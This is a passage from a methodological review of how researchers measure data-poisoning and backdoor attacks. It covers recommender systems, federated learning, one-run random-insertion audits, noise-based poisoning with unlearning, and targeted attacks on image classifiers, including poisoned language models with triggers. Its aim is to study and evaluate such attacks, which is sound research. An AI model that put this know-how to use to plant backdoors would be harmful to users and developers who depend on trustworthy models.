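Zhang and colleagues attacked recommenders that work like language models, generating a code for the next item piece by piece. They added fake histories to the training data in which a rarely bought target came right after a popular trigger item, so that the system would recommend the target to people who had just chosen the trigger. They measured the attack's effect, or lift, as the difference between runs in the target's hit ratio on histories ending with the trigger. When fake histories made up 1% of the training histories, even randomly composed ones gave a lift of 43.3 points on a dataset of industrial products. Without the trigger in the fake histories, the lift was 0.1 points.

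They also checked whether the system still served other users well. For histories that did not end with a trigger, they measured how often the top ten recommendations included the item the user chose next.

| Dataset | No poison | 0.5% poison | 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Office products | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

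Zhang and colleagues describe the first two datasets as stable and the third as having a "minor drop". The fall from 0.06 to 0.04 is small in absolute terms, but it means that a third of the correct recommendations disappeared. Allowing for rounding, the loss could be between 18% and 46%.

The damage does not increase steadily with the amount of poison. On MicroLens, doubling the poison halved the damage, and on industrial products the poisoned models did better than the clean one. Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of this. MicroLens has 4,730 test interactions, and if nearly all of them counted, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 0.0045. A drop of 0.02 is more than four times that, although the true drop could be as small as 0.01 before rounding.

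Seed variance is a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues name one seed, 42, and don't report the spread between runs. The gain of 0.02 on industrial products is also about three standard errors, and it is hard to see why fake purchases would help a system predict real ones. If chance differences between training runs produced that gain, they could also have produced the loss on MicroLens. The six changes from the clean models average about +0.002, so the table gives no good evidence of general harm, but it can't rule out a serious loss on one dataset. If the poison had no effect, the six changes imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.011 between runs. An evaluator would then need about ten clean and ten poisoned runs for a true change of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

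The results of Mao and colleagues on MovieLens-1M suggest that this much variation is not unusual. Their paper reports two clean hit ratios for each model, one beside each amount of poison, but the two should agree because a clean model contains no poison. For Mult-VAE, the ratios were 6.41% and 7.04%, a difference of about six users if the published rates are fractions of 952 users, as they appear to be. The smaller attack, which used a single fake profile, raised the hit ratio by the equivalent of two users.

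The main attack of Zhang and colleagues had a lift of about 23 points on MicroLens with either amount of poison, which is far too large for noise of this size to explain. Their comparisons between attacks are less reliable. On office products with 1% poison, their method had a lift of 33.9 points, compared with 33.5 for randomly composed histories. The lift of one older attack fell from 11.5 to 5.0 points on the same dataset when the poison doubled, so lifts may vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attack.

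Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a positive lift does not prove that the target gained only on triggered histories. Their results on untriggered histories can't show whether it also gained there, because they measure how often users got the right item, not how often they got the attacker's item.

### When recommendations shape later clicks

When an attack adds fake accounts to a fixed dataset, the genuine users' records are identical in the clean and poisoned runs. On a working platform, they are identical only until the system is first retrained. After that, the poisoned system shows the target item to real people, some of them click on it, and their clicks become training data for the next version.

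Results from Yang and colleagues suggest how quickly this could matter. On their dataset of musical instruments, with 1,429 real users and about 43 fake ones, the attack reached a hit ratio of 56% on one review-based system, or roughly 800 real users. If one in twenty of them clicked on the target (an invented rate), the next training set would contain about 40 genuine records favouring the target, nearly as many as the attacker planted. Deleting every fake account would then remove only about half of the target's support.

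An evaluator should still exclude the fake accounts from the score, but the attack partly shapes how genuine users behave, so they are not an untouched control group. Excluding genuine users who already know the item can even hide the attack's success. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 genuine users see the target item in the first round and 100 of them click on it. Those 100 now know the item and are excluded from the next score. If the other 200 see it again, the hit ratio falls from 30% to 200/900, or 22%, although the attack has not weakened. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping all 1,000 users in the count and recording who has seen the target at least once.

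Feedback could also work against the attacker. Wang and colleagues note that research has concentrated on immediate effects, and that new data may dilute the poison as a platform keeps retraining. Whether feedback helps or hurts the attack probably depends on whether people who see the target like it, which a fixed dataset can't show. Gu and colleagues had a related difficulty with their simulated fake users, who choose from whatever the platform shows them. The researchers could not reproduce a live platform's choices offline, so they showed items according to popularity instead.

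A simulation could measure the whole effect by modeling the same genuine users on two copies of a platform, one poisoned and one clean, and comparing their results after several rounds. A third copy would separate the poison's direct effect from the feedback. It would receive the attacker's records but take its genuine clicks from the clean copy, so users' reactions to poisoned recommendations could not explain any difference between those two copies.

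## Federated learning: scoring the shared model round by round

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one model without handing over their data. Google introduced the method and has used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants, or clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns only the change in the model's weights. The server averages these changes and adds the result to the shared model:

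Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + Σ wᵢΔᵢ

where Gₜ is the shared model after round t, Δᵢ is the change from client i, and wᵢ is that client's share of the data held by the round's clients. The usual name for this rule is federated averaging.

An attacker who controls some of the clients can poison the data they train on, and the server can't inspect that data. Because each round starts from the previous round's model, a poisoned update can keep affecting the shared model after the malicious client stops participating.

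Most experiments use a simulator, a program that runs the server and all the clients on one or more computers. The evaluator can test the shared model on plain and triggered inputs after every round, and the only extra computation is the testing itself. Most of the experiments described so far gave one clean accuracy and one attack success rate (ASR). A run of 500 rounds gives 500 of each, although they all come from the same training run.

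### Idealised and practical conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a simulator, TFLlib, to check whether published attacks remain strong under realistic conditions. It has 100 clients, and the server picks 10 at random in each round. The six datasets contain photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten characters (FEMNIST), news articles (AGNews), film reviews (IMDB), and tables of shopping records (Purchase100) and hospital records (Texas100). The image models train for 2,000 rounds and the others for 500. The server uses plain federated averaging with no defence, because that is what most real platforms offer. Of the 14 platforms they compared, 11 listed no protection against poisoning.

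In the idealised condition, all clients have a similar mix of data, do the same amount of training and always return their updates. In the practical condition, the mix of classes differs between clients, some clients train less, and some do not return an update. FEMNIST is a partial exception because it keeps its natural division by writer in both conditions.

Chen and colleagues also object to earlier experiments that put a fixed number of attackers in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker needs to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. TFLlib's experiments use poison ratios from 1% to 10%, apparently the share of clients that are malicious. With the same random selection, a single malicious client takes part in one round out of ten on average, and even with ten malicious clients, about a third of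 the rounds include none of them.

### Averaging the last tenth of training

When attackers take part irregularly, the attack success rate after the last round depends partly on whether one of them has just contributed. Chen and colleagues therefore report the mean and spread of three quantities across all rounds in the last tenth of training.

| Quantity in each round | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
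| ASR | BSA | BSV |
| Accuracy lost compared with a normally trained model | BDA | BDV |
| Clean accuracy | ACC | ACCV |

The first pair is for backdoors, and its names stand for "backdoor specificity accuracy" and "variance". The second is for Byzantine attacks, which lower performance on everything. The third measures how much a backdoor reduces ordinary performance.

Suppose a run lasts 100 rounds and a malicious client takes part in rounds 94 and 100. The invented ASRs for the last ten rounds are as follows.

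| Round | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 62 | 58 | 55 | 91 | 84 | 77 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 96 |

The ten values add up to 720, so the BSA is 72%. Their squared distances from 72 add up to 1,852, so the BSV is √(1,852/10), or 13.6 points. Testing only the final model would give 96%, or 61% if the run had stopped one round earlier. The mean of 72% describes the late stage of this run better than either figure.

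Despite its name, BSV is a standard deviation, because its formula takes the square root. The printed formulas also contain a small counting error. In a run of 500 rounds, they sum the 51 values from round 450 to round 500 but divide by 50, so an attack that succeeded every time would get a BSA of 102%. The excess would be 0.5% with 2,000 rounds and 5% with 200. Even if Chen and colleagues' code repeats the error, it is harmless in their experiments, but it could matter to someone who applies the formula to a short run.

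BSV also doesn't distinguish a steady trend from instability. If the ASR rose evenly from 60% to 80% over the last tenth of training, the BSV would be about 6 points. An attack that fluctuated around 70% without getting stronger could have the same BSV. A graph of the ASR over time shows the difference.

### Uneven attacks and a collapsed classifier

In the idealised condition, several attacks had a BSA near 100% on many datasets, with little irregularity as the poison ratio changed. In the practical condition, the results depended heavily on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, the EdgeCase attack worked at every poison ratio, while DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin did much worse. Several attacks still reached a high BSA on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets. On the image and tabular datasets, even attacks with a competitive BSA could have a large BSV.

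Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to random participation and partly to the differences between clients. The settings they list for the two conditions differ only in the clients' data, training and connections. Random participation can explain the gap only if the idealised runs chose their clients differently, which is unclear from the paper. The three listed differences also change together, so the comparison can't show which weakened the attacks. The Replace attack may also have done badly because it normally works by scaling up the malicious update, which the practical threat model forbids.

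In the most instructive result, DBA on Purchase100 reached a high BSA at one poison ratio, and clean accuracy collapsed at the same ratio. Chen and colleagues conclude that such an attack would be hard to hide, but there may not have been a working backdoor at all. Purchase100 has 100 classes. If a broken model gave every input the attacker's label, with or without the trigger, its ASR would be 100% and its clean accuracy about 1%, assuming equally common classes. Alternatively, the model could have made varied mistakes on inputs without the trigger and still responded specifically to the trigger.

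The within-run contrast would distinguish these cases, but it requires the share of plain inputs that get the attacker's label, which TFLlib does not measure. Computing this share would take no further training, since the simulator already runs the plain test inputs through the model.

The evaluator should compute this contrast in each round before averaging. Suppose a model alternates between a working state, with 80% accuracy and an ASR of 1%, and a collapsed state, with 1% accuracy and an ASR of 100%. Its average accuracy is about 40% and its BSA about 50%. These averages suggest a moderately successful backdoor that causes a large loss of accuracy, even though the trigger has no effect in any round.

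### Successive rounds are not repeated runs

BSV looks like the spread that an evaluator would get from repeating an experiment, but it measures something else. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so neighbouring ASRs tend to be similar. If the correlation between neighbouring rounds is ρ and shrinks by the same factor with every further round, the variance of the mean over m rounds is approximately

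(σ²/m) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of single rounds. With a correlation of 0.9, the second factor is 19, and 50 rounds contain about as much information as three independent ones. Chen and colleagues don't report the correlation, so 0.9 is only an illustration. The evaluator also scores the same test inputs every time, so averaging over rounds does little to reduce the error from a finite test set.

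More rounds would not solve the main problem, because some random choices happen only once per run. The server draws new clients every round, and BSV includes the effect of those draws. But the initial weights, the division of the data among clients and the choice of malicious clients stay fixed throughout the run.

These fixed choices probably matter more in the practical condition. TFLlib divides the data with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, found that this method gave clients very different amounts of data, although their settings were more uneven than TFLlib's. Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data, so if the attacker controls one client out of 100, the result may depend on whether that client happens to get a lot of data. Only another run with a different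 draw would show whether it does.

BSV can therefore be much smaller or much larger than seed variance. An attack might settle at 95% in one run and 40% in another, with a BSV of one point in both. Another attack might swing between 20% and 100% in every run but always average about 60%. Its high BSV would correctly indicate that it is unstable over time, although its BSA would be easy to reproduce.

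To measure seed variance, the evaluator should reduce each run to one BSA and compare the BSAs across runs. Suppose the run in the table above had a BSA of 72% and two runs with other seeds had 45% and 88%. The mean is 68%, the standard deviation between runs is 22 points, and the standard error of the mean is 12.5 points. Treating the ten rounds of the first run as independent would have given a standard error of 13.6/√10, or 4.3 points, which is far too small.

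Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. If each of the six attacks ran on both image datasets and four ran on each of the others, as the paper describes, the five poison ratios and two conditions make 280 combinations. Running each combination with three seeds would have required 840 runs. Testing fewer poison ratios would have freed some computing time for repeated runs.

The lack of repetition makes one of the main findings less certain, that raising the poison ratio in the practical condition often made an attack weaker. Chen and colleagues infer that a larger budget does not guarantee a stronger attack, but differences between seeds could produce the same irregular curves. These differences can be large in federated learning. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) reports spreads of 0.10 to 0.31 between seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1, in its more demanding tests. The broad contrast between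 the two conditions is more reliable than the shape of any one curve because it appears across several attacks and datasets.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the mean and variance of accuracy and ASR over seeds as well as training epochs in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*. Unlike in TFLlib, the parties in their study hold different information about the same people, but the advice applies equally to TFLlib.

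### Baselines for accuracy and for the trigger

TFLlib defines accuracy lost in round t as the accuracy of a normally trained model minus that of the poisoned model in the same round. This compares two runs, so it requires a separate clean run that is also scored every round. BDV, the spread of this difference, includes the fluctuations of both runs. If each accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points and the two vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, even if the attack does nothing. Using the same seed for both runs, so that they choose the same sequence of clients, could remove some of this noise.

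Chen and colleagues omit the results for Byzantine attacks from the published version, and for backdoors they report clean accuracy instead of accuracy lost. Readers can recognize a collapse in accuracy without a clean run for comparison, but not a two-point loss or a small rise in ACCV, because different clients contribute in each round and accuracy would vary somewhat even without an attack.

BSA has no clean baseline either. This probably matters little on Purchase100, which has 100 classes, but IMDB has only two, so ordinary mistakes could account for part of the ASR there. A BSA of 60% on one dataset would therefore not be comparable to 60% on the other.

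Training in rounds offers one kind of baseline without a separate run. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, starts from a model that has already converged on clean data. The attack lasts 300 rounds, and training then continues for another 300 without the attackers to show how long the backdoor persists. If the evaluator tests triggered inputs just before the attack, the result shows how the same model responded to the trigger while it was still clean.

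A before-and-after comparison still includes the effect of 300 more rounds of ordinary training, which should be small if the model has converged. Training a second copy from the same starting point without attackers would measure that effect directly, and would take only another 300 rounds rather than a whole training run.

The evaluator can also calculate a baseline when the ASR is averaged over the possible target classes, as Zhao and colleagues do. If the choice of target has no influence on how a system labels triggered inputs, the average ASR over C classes is 1/C, because each input gets exactly one label and the shares for all the classes add up to 100%. That is 5.56% for 18 classes and 33.33% for three. One of the attacks they tested, BAEVFL, had exactly these averages on an 18-class dataset and a three-class one. An attacker with no control over the label would get the same scores,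 so the 33.33% is not evidence that the attack partly succeeded.

### Two reviews of federated poisoning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), ran a far larger comparison than Chen and colleagues, with 15 attacks, 17 defences and 2,040 combinations of settings. Every client took part in every round, and either 20% or 48% of clients were malicious, depending on the training algorithm. DBA was among the strongest attacks that altered training data. It was less successful on the tabular datasets in TFLlib, which fits the argument that earlier experiments gave attackers too much power. The type of data could also explain the difference, because *SoK* used only images (MNIST and CIFAR-10). In a separate test in *SoK*, raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% increased the ASRs of three attacks by roughly 4% to 37%.

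They report accuracy and ASR as averages over the defences and give no spread between rounds or seeds. These averages can hide large differences. DBA's mean ASR on MNIST was 39.6%, but the four figures it averages, for two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, ranged from 18.4% to 59.1%. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell how much of that range is due to chance.

To rank attacks by both success and cost, Zhang, Liu and colleagues define

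targeted attack impact = accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack + ASR

with both terms as fractions, so a perfect backdoor scores 2. The first term requires a clean run, but the second is an uncorrected ASR. From the published MNIST averages, the attack called model replacement has an impact of 69.9/95.1 + 0.584, or 1.32, while DBA has 93.3/95.1 + 0.396, or 1.38. DBA ranks higher although its ASR is 19 points lower, because it does much less damage to ordinary accuracy.

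Adding the two terms can give opposite extremes the same score. An attack that does nothing has an impact of about 1, since accuracy is unchanged and the ASR is near zero. A model that gives the attacker's label to every input also scores about 1 if there are many classes, because its accuracy is near zero and its ASR is 100%. DBA's result on Purchase100 could therefore look much like that of an attack that had no effect. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting success, stability and cost separately, which avoids this problem.

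Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common faults in their experiments. About 30% of the papers tested only on MNIST, which is hard to poison even without a good defence, and about half gave all clients similar data. Only 4% reported results for individual clients. None of the six faults concerns repeated seeds or variation between rounds, so a paper could avoid all six and still report only a single run.

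Their advice on metrics addresses a different kind of variation, between clients and between classes, which a single run can measure. On FEMNIST, an attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, but the effect varied widely between clients, and most ended up below 66%. In another experiment, they removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class except one. An attack then lowered overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, while the average of the ten class accuracies fell from 52% to 27%. The class that kept all its images dominated the overall score and lost less accuracy than most.

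The same could happen with backdoors, since a trigger may work on some classes or some clients' data and fail on others. TFLlib could measure this without further training, because it sets aside test data from each client before pooling it to score the shared model.

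## Random insertion: building a control group into one training run

The hundreds of scores from a federated run all come from the same poison in the same model, so they can't show what the model would have done without it. An evaluator who controls the training data can build that comparison into a single run. They prepare many insertions, each with its own trigger, and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, they test the model on all the triggers. Its responses to the triggers left out of the training data show how it reacts to such phrases or patches when it has never seen them.

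Souly and colleagues used a similar but wrong trigger as their control, but that trigger may differ from the real one in some way that matters. If coin flips decide which triggers to insert, the choice can't favour triggers that happen to work well on their own, so the inserted and omitted triggers differ only by chance before training. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) compares such designs to experiments in which pieces of training data are the subjects.

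### The procedure

The method comes from research on privacy. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, used it to test claims of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the outcome of training. Earlier tests typically trained a model hundreds of times, with and without one record. Some researchers had already tested many records in one run, but without a proof that the resulting figures were valid. Steinke and colleagues supplied the proof. Their procedure has five steps:

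1. Prepare a number of insertions and flip a fair coin for each. Heads means that it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once on the ordinary data and the included insertions.
3. Score every insertion, whether or not it went in. When they tested only the final model, Steinke and colleagues based the score on the model's loss on the insertion. For a backdoor, the score could be how often the insertion's trigger produces the attacker's behaviour.
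4. Guess that the highest scores belong to included insertions and the lowest to excluded ones. The evaluator may decline to guess about those in the middle.
5. Check the guesses against the coins.

Suppose that there are 100 insertions and that the coins put 53 of them into the training data. The evaluator guesses "included" for the 50 with the highest scores and "left out" for the rest. Of the 50 highest, 34 had gone in, and of the 50 lowest, 31 had stayed out, which makes 65 correct guesses. If insertion had no effect, the scores would have no connection with the coins, and the probability of 65 or more correct guesses would be

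Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002, summed from k = 65 to 100.

Even 59 correct guesses would have had a probability below 5%.

This calculation assumes only that the coin flips are independent, which the evaluator can ensure. The scores don't have to be independent, and they aren't, because they all come from one model. If that model reacts strongly to every odd phrase, all 100 scores go up together. The evaluator also has to fix the number of guesses before looking at the coin flips. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the best result, and they acknowledge that this lowers the true confidence level.

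The guesses show that insertion had an effect, and the difference between the average scores shows its size. Suppose the included triggers produce the attacker's behaviour on 31% of prompts on average and the excluded ones on 12%, so the effect of insertion is 19 percentage points. If the rates have a standard deviation of 25 points among the included triggers and 20 among the excluded ones, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/53 + 20²/47), or 4.5 points. The sample size is the number of triggers, so testing each one on a thousand more prompts would not make up for having only 53 in one group.

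### From correct guesses to a bound

Steinke and colleagues use the number of correct guesses to compute a lower bound on ε, the usual measure of a training procedure's privacy loss. In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so at ε = 0 the record has no effect on the probabilities.

Before training, each insertion has a 50% chance of being in the data. Once the evaluator sees the trained model w, Bayes' rule gives

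P(in | w) = P(w | in) / (P(w | in) + P(w | out))

Because P(w | in) is at most e^ε times P(w | out), the result is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The same limit applies to guesses of "left out". For ε = 1.1 the limit is 75%, so no scoring method can be expected to guess correctly more often than that. The limit also holds for the second insertion, even if the guesser knows how the first coin landed, and for each later insertion, even if the guesser knows all the earlier tosses. The number of correct guesses out of r therefore can't tend to be higher than the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

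To get a bound with 95% confidence, the evaluator finds the ε at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of correct guesses would be 5%. For 65 correct guesses out of 100, this corresponds to a success rate of about 56%, so ε is at least ln(0.564/0.436), or about 0.26. At least one insertion therefore makes some outcome of training at least about 1.3 times as likely. With 650 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound would rise to about 0.51, because the proportion of correct guesses varies less by chance in larger samples. For someone studying poison, the difference of 19 points is more useful than ε, because ε doesn't show which outcome became more likely.

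In their strongest audit, Steinke and colleagues inserted 5,000 artificial updates into the training of a CIFAR-10 classifier and could observe every step. The classifier used DP-SGD, a method that adds noise to hide the influence of single examples. Where theory guaranteed an ε of at most 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At the weakest guarantee, an ε of at most 8, the classifier's accuracy was 76%, compared with 78% without the audit.

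An attacker who poisons a dataset can usually add only records, so the relevant test is the one in which Steinke and colleagues inserted images and looked only at the final model. This test was much less sensitive. The bounds got considerably weaker as they added ordinary training data, and inserting more images did not always help. They suggest that a model can't memorise all the inserted images when there are too many.

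*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant that groups the insertions into sets and trains on one from each. The evaluator then guesses which insertion was used from each set. With sets of ten, a blind guess is right 10% of the time. The amount of poison is also fixed, whereas flipping a coin for each of 100 insertions could easily result in anywhere from 40 to 60 being included.

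### Noise with a known baseline

In a coin-flip design, half the insertions are kept out of training for comparison. If the evaluator knows in advance what scores to expect when there is no effect, all the insertions can go into training. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) used random noise to do this in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They were testing machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training records without retraining the model from scratch.

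Their Gaussian poisoning adds noise to some training images and leaves the labels alone. For each pixel value, they draw an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and they keep a record of the numbers. After training, they compute for each image

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

where ξ is the noise they added and g is the gradient, a list of how fast the model's loss on the original image would change with each pixel value. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is σ times the length of g.

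If the model never saw the noise, g is independent of ξ. The numerator is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖g‖. Dividing by σ‖g‖ gives a standard normal distribution, whatever the model or the image. This distribution is the baseline, so a clean-trained model is not needed to estimate it.

In one test, Pawelczyk and colleagues added noise to 750 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. If the noise had no effect, the average of 750 values of I would have a standard error of 1/√750, or 0.037.

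| Noise | Average of I, absolute size | Distance from zero in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly drawn, never in training | 0.013 | 0.4 |
| In training, before unlearning | 0.346 | 9.5 |
| In training, after unlearning | 0.234 | 6.4 |

About two-thirds of the trace therefore survived unlearning, which here meant further training on clean data with random noise in the updates. The last two averages are negative in the histograms, although according to the accompanying text they should be positive. A negative value makes sense because training lowers the loss on the noisy image, so the loss should fall as the original image moves towards the noisy one.

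The effect on a single image is small. With an average shift of 0.346, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen noise would catch only 2.4% of the noise that was in the training data. The result is clear only because it averages over 750 images.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, each with up to a tenth of the original training compute, and none could remove every type of poison. A classifier trained with 750 poisoned images designed to lower its overall accuracy scored 81.67%. Ten epochs of further training on clean data raised this to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% of a model retrained without the poison. But the same method usually failed to remove Gaussian poison or poison aimed at particular images.

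A high value of I shows that the model retains a trace of the poison, but it doesn't show that the poison does harm. Poisoning with Gaussian noise, for example, doesn't train the model to behave in any particular way and hardly affects test accuracy. Computing I also requires the model's gradients, so the method doesn't work when an evaluator can see only the model's answers.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, adapted the method to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by adding noise to the numerical form of its input tokens. They could still detect the noise at the end of training, more easily when they had added it late. A single average over a long run therefore combines the weak effects of early noise with the stronger effects of late noise.

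Evaluators can use a similar shortcut with backdoors. If they draw triggers at random from a large pool, they can insert all of them during training and draw new ones afterward as the control group. The baseline response to random triggers isn't known from theory, so evaluators still have to measure the model's response to the new ones.

### Insertions that affect each other

In the coin-flip design, each of the 100 insertions needs its own trigger. If they all share one, the model learns it from the insertions that went in and responds the same way when the evaluator tests the ones that stayed out. Even if the poison raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1% to 60%, both groups would score 60% and the measured effect would be zero.

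Separate triggers may not be enough, because the model could learn to produce the attacker's behaviour in response to any odd phrase. A chat model that Souly and colleagues poisoned sometimes reacted to a phrase that only resembled its trigger. Giving each trigger its own target behaviour, such as a different made-up word, should reduce this spillover.

König and colleagues call the underlying assumption "no interference", meaning that treating one unit must not change another's outcome. They point out that this assumption is harder to satisfy in single-run designs, because all the units share the same model parameters, and that researchers have rarely discussed it.

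*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a procedure outputs only whether the number of included insertions is odd or even. Adding or removing any one insertion always changes the output, so each has the largest possible effect. Yet with three or more insertions, an auditor who sees only the output can do no better than guess at random, because working out whether one insertion was included requires knowing which of the others were.

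Interference can make the guessing test miss a real effect, but it can't produce a false alarm. If no insertion affects anything, there is nothing to interfere, and the bound of Steinke and colleagues holds however the insertions interact. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, measured interference among 1,000 insertions in a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured how much including each insertion changed its score, and how much that change varied with the choice of other insertions. They then designed insertions that the model would represent as differently as possible from one another. This reduced their measure of interference about tenfold and raised the share of included insertions they could detect from 11% to 31%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The new insertions may also have been easier to detect for other reasons.

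One-run audits can give weak bounds even without interference. Keinan and colleagues audited a simulated training procedure with an ε of 2, using 1,000 insertions that each affected a different parameter to prevent interference. The average bound was 0.49. With 100 guesses per audit, the bound would have been about 1.5 even at the highest success rate that an ε of 2 allows, about 88%. The rest of the shortfall comes from the gap between the worst case, which defines ε, and the typical case, which an audit observes. Putting eight insertions on each parameter raised the bound to 0.62, because the evaluator could choose the 100 clearest cases from a larger number. As more insertions were added per parameter, interference eventually outweighed this advantage.

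Keinan and colleagues also propose revealing the result of each coin flip after the evaluator has guessed it. If the evaluator can tell from the model only that five of eight insertions were included, each revealed result narrows down the others. They prove that the bound stays valid. In a simplified test, it kept improving with more insertions per parameter, while the ordinary bound got worse beyond five per parameter.

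Measuring interference as Dagréou and colleagues did requires retraining with many different sets of insertions, which gives up the main advantage of the design. Bordt and Pawelczyk used a check that takes less compute. They ran ten experiments in one training run, including one on backdoors, which together changed 1.8% of the training data. To look for interactions, they continued training a partly trained model for a few steps on the data of one experiment and measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each experiment and then for all of them together. They found no interactions among the ten experiments. The test could detect interactions where researchers expected them, since training on the answers to one science test (ARC Easy) raised accuracy on a harder one (ARC Challenge) by 6.2 points.

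That result is reassuring for ten experiments on different subjects, but it may not hold for 100 backdoors of the same kind. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviour may interact. A test over a few training steps could also miss an interaction that takes a whole run to develop.

### The effect of one insertion and of the whole attack

In the invented example, the included triggers had an ASR of 31% and the excluded ones 12%. The 19-point difference is the average effect of adding one insertion to a model that has also learned from about half of the others. If a model trained on clean data responds to 2% of the same triggers, the whole attack raised the rate by 29 points for the included triggers and by 10 points for the excluded ones. Comparing the two groups measures only the 19 points, because both groups share the 10 points of spillover, which can be measured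 only with a clean run.

Spillover could also make the effect look larger than it is. If the model learned from the included triggers to ignore any phrase that doesn't exactly match one of them, the excluded triggers might drop below 2%, and the difference between the groups would exceed the effect of the whole attack on the included triggers.

The difference also includes any effect of adding text at all, since nothing replaces an excluded insertion. An evaluator can remove this effect by putting a harmless record (a placebo injection) in place of each excluded insertion.

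Each insertion also has to be large enough for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. If each of 100 triggers appeared in a single document, the coin-flip design might find no effect, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the attack doesn't work. To study a 250-document attack, the evaluator should flip one coin for each packet of 250 documents. About fifty of the 100 packets would go in. Based on Souly and colleagues' figures, they would make up roughly 0.18% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.008% for the largest, far less than the share that Bordt and Pawelczyk changed. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated test questions, compared with 55.51% for the original, so fifty packets probably wouldn't harm a model's general performance. König and colleagues note that more insertions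 make the estimate more precise but move the model further from the one the evaluator wanted to study.

### Repeating the run

Random insertion in a single run does not measure how results vary between seeds. Keinan and colleagues describe a procedure that outputs all of its training data with probability p and otherwise outputs nothing. The auditor's expected share of correct guesses is 1/2 + p/2, or 55% if p is 10%. But in nine runs out of ten the auditor would guess correctly about half the time, and in the tenth the auditor would guess correctly every time. A backdoor that takes hold with only some seeds would behave similarly, and adding more triggers to one run would not help measure that variation.

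The same applies to less extreme cases. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all test results from one training run share its noise, so their errors are correlated. Subtracting the excluded group's results from the included group's removes noise that shifts both equally, but it leaves any variation in how well the run learned its insertions. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray (2025) report that with existing methods the same training example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. They propose a measure that accounts for this randomness but still needs only one run, and they use it to find poisoned examples in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

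Dagréou and colleagues repeated their audit 15 times. The detection rate averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 7 points and a minimum of 17%. The limited number of insertions would account for a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, so some of the variation probably came from the training runs.

If a second run is possible, the evaluator could usefully reverse every coin flip and change the seed. Each trigger would then be in the training data for one run and out of it for the other, which removes the natural differences between triggers from the comparison. The two runs would also give separate estimates of the effect. If the first were 19 points and the second 45, each with a standard error of 4.5, the gap would be about four times its own standard error, and the evaluator would know that the choice of triggers could not explain it.

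## Image classifiers: how targets, retraining and lost data change the result

An evaluator testing a backdoor can add the trigger to thousands of test images and get a success rate from one trained model. Many targeted attacks have no trigger and try to make the model assign one unaltered photograph, the target, to a particular wrong class. The target has no corrupted version, so the evaluator can't compare clean and corrupted results within one run. Each trained model gives one success or failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore the share of trained models in which the attack succeeds, rather than a share of test images, and even a rough estimate takes many training runs.

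### Ten targets and eight retrainings

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) drew ten random settings, each with its own target image, attacker's class and set of training images to poison. For each setting, they made one poisoned copy of CIFAR-10 and trained eight models on it, each from new starting weights. They averaged the eight results, then reported the mean of the ten averages and its standard error. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, they trained only one model per setting.

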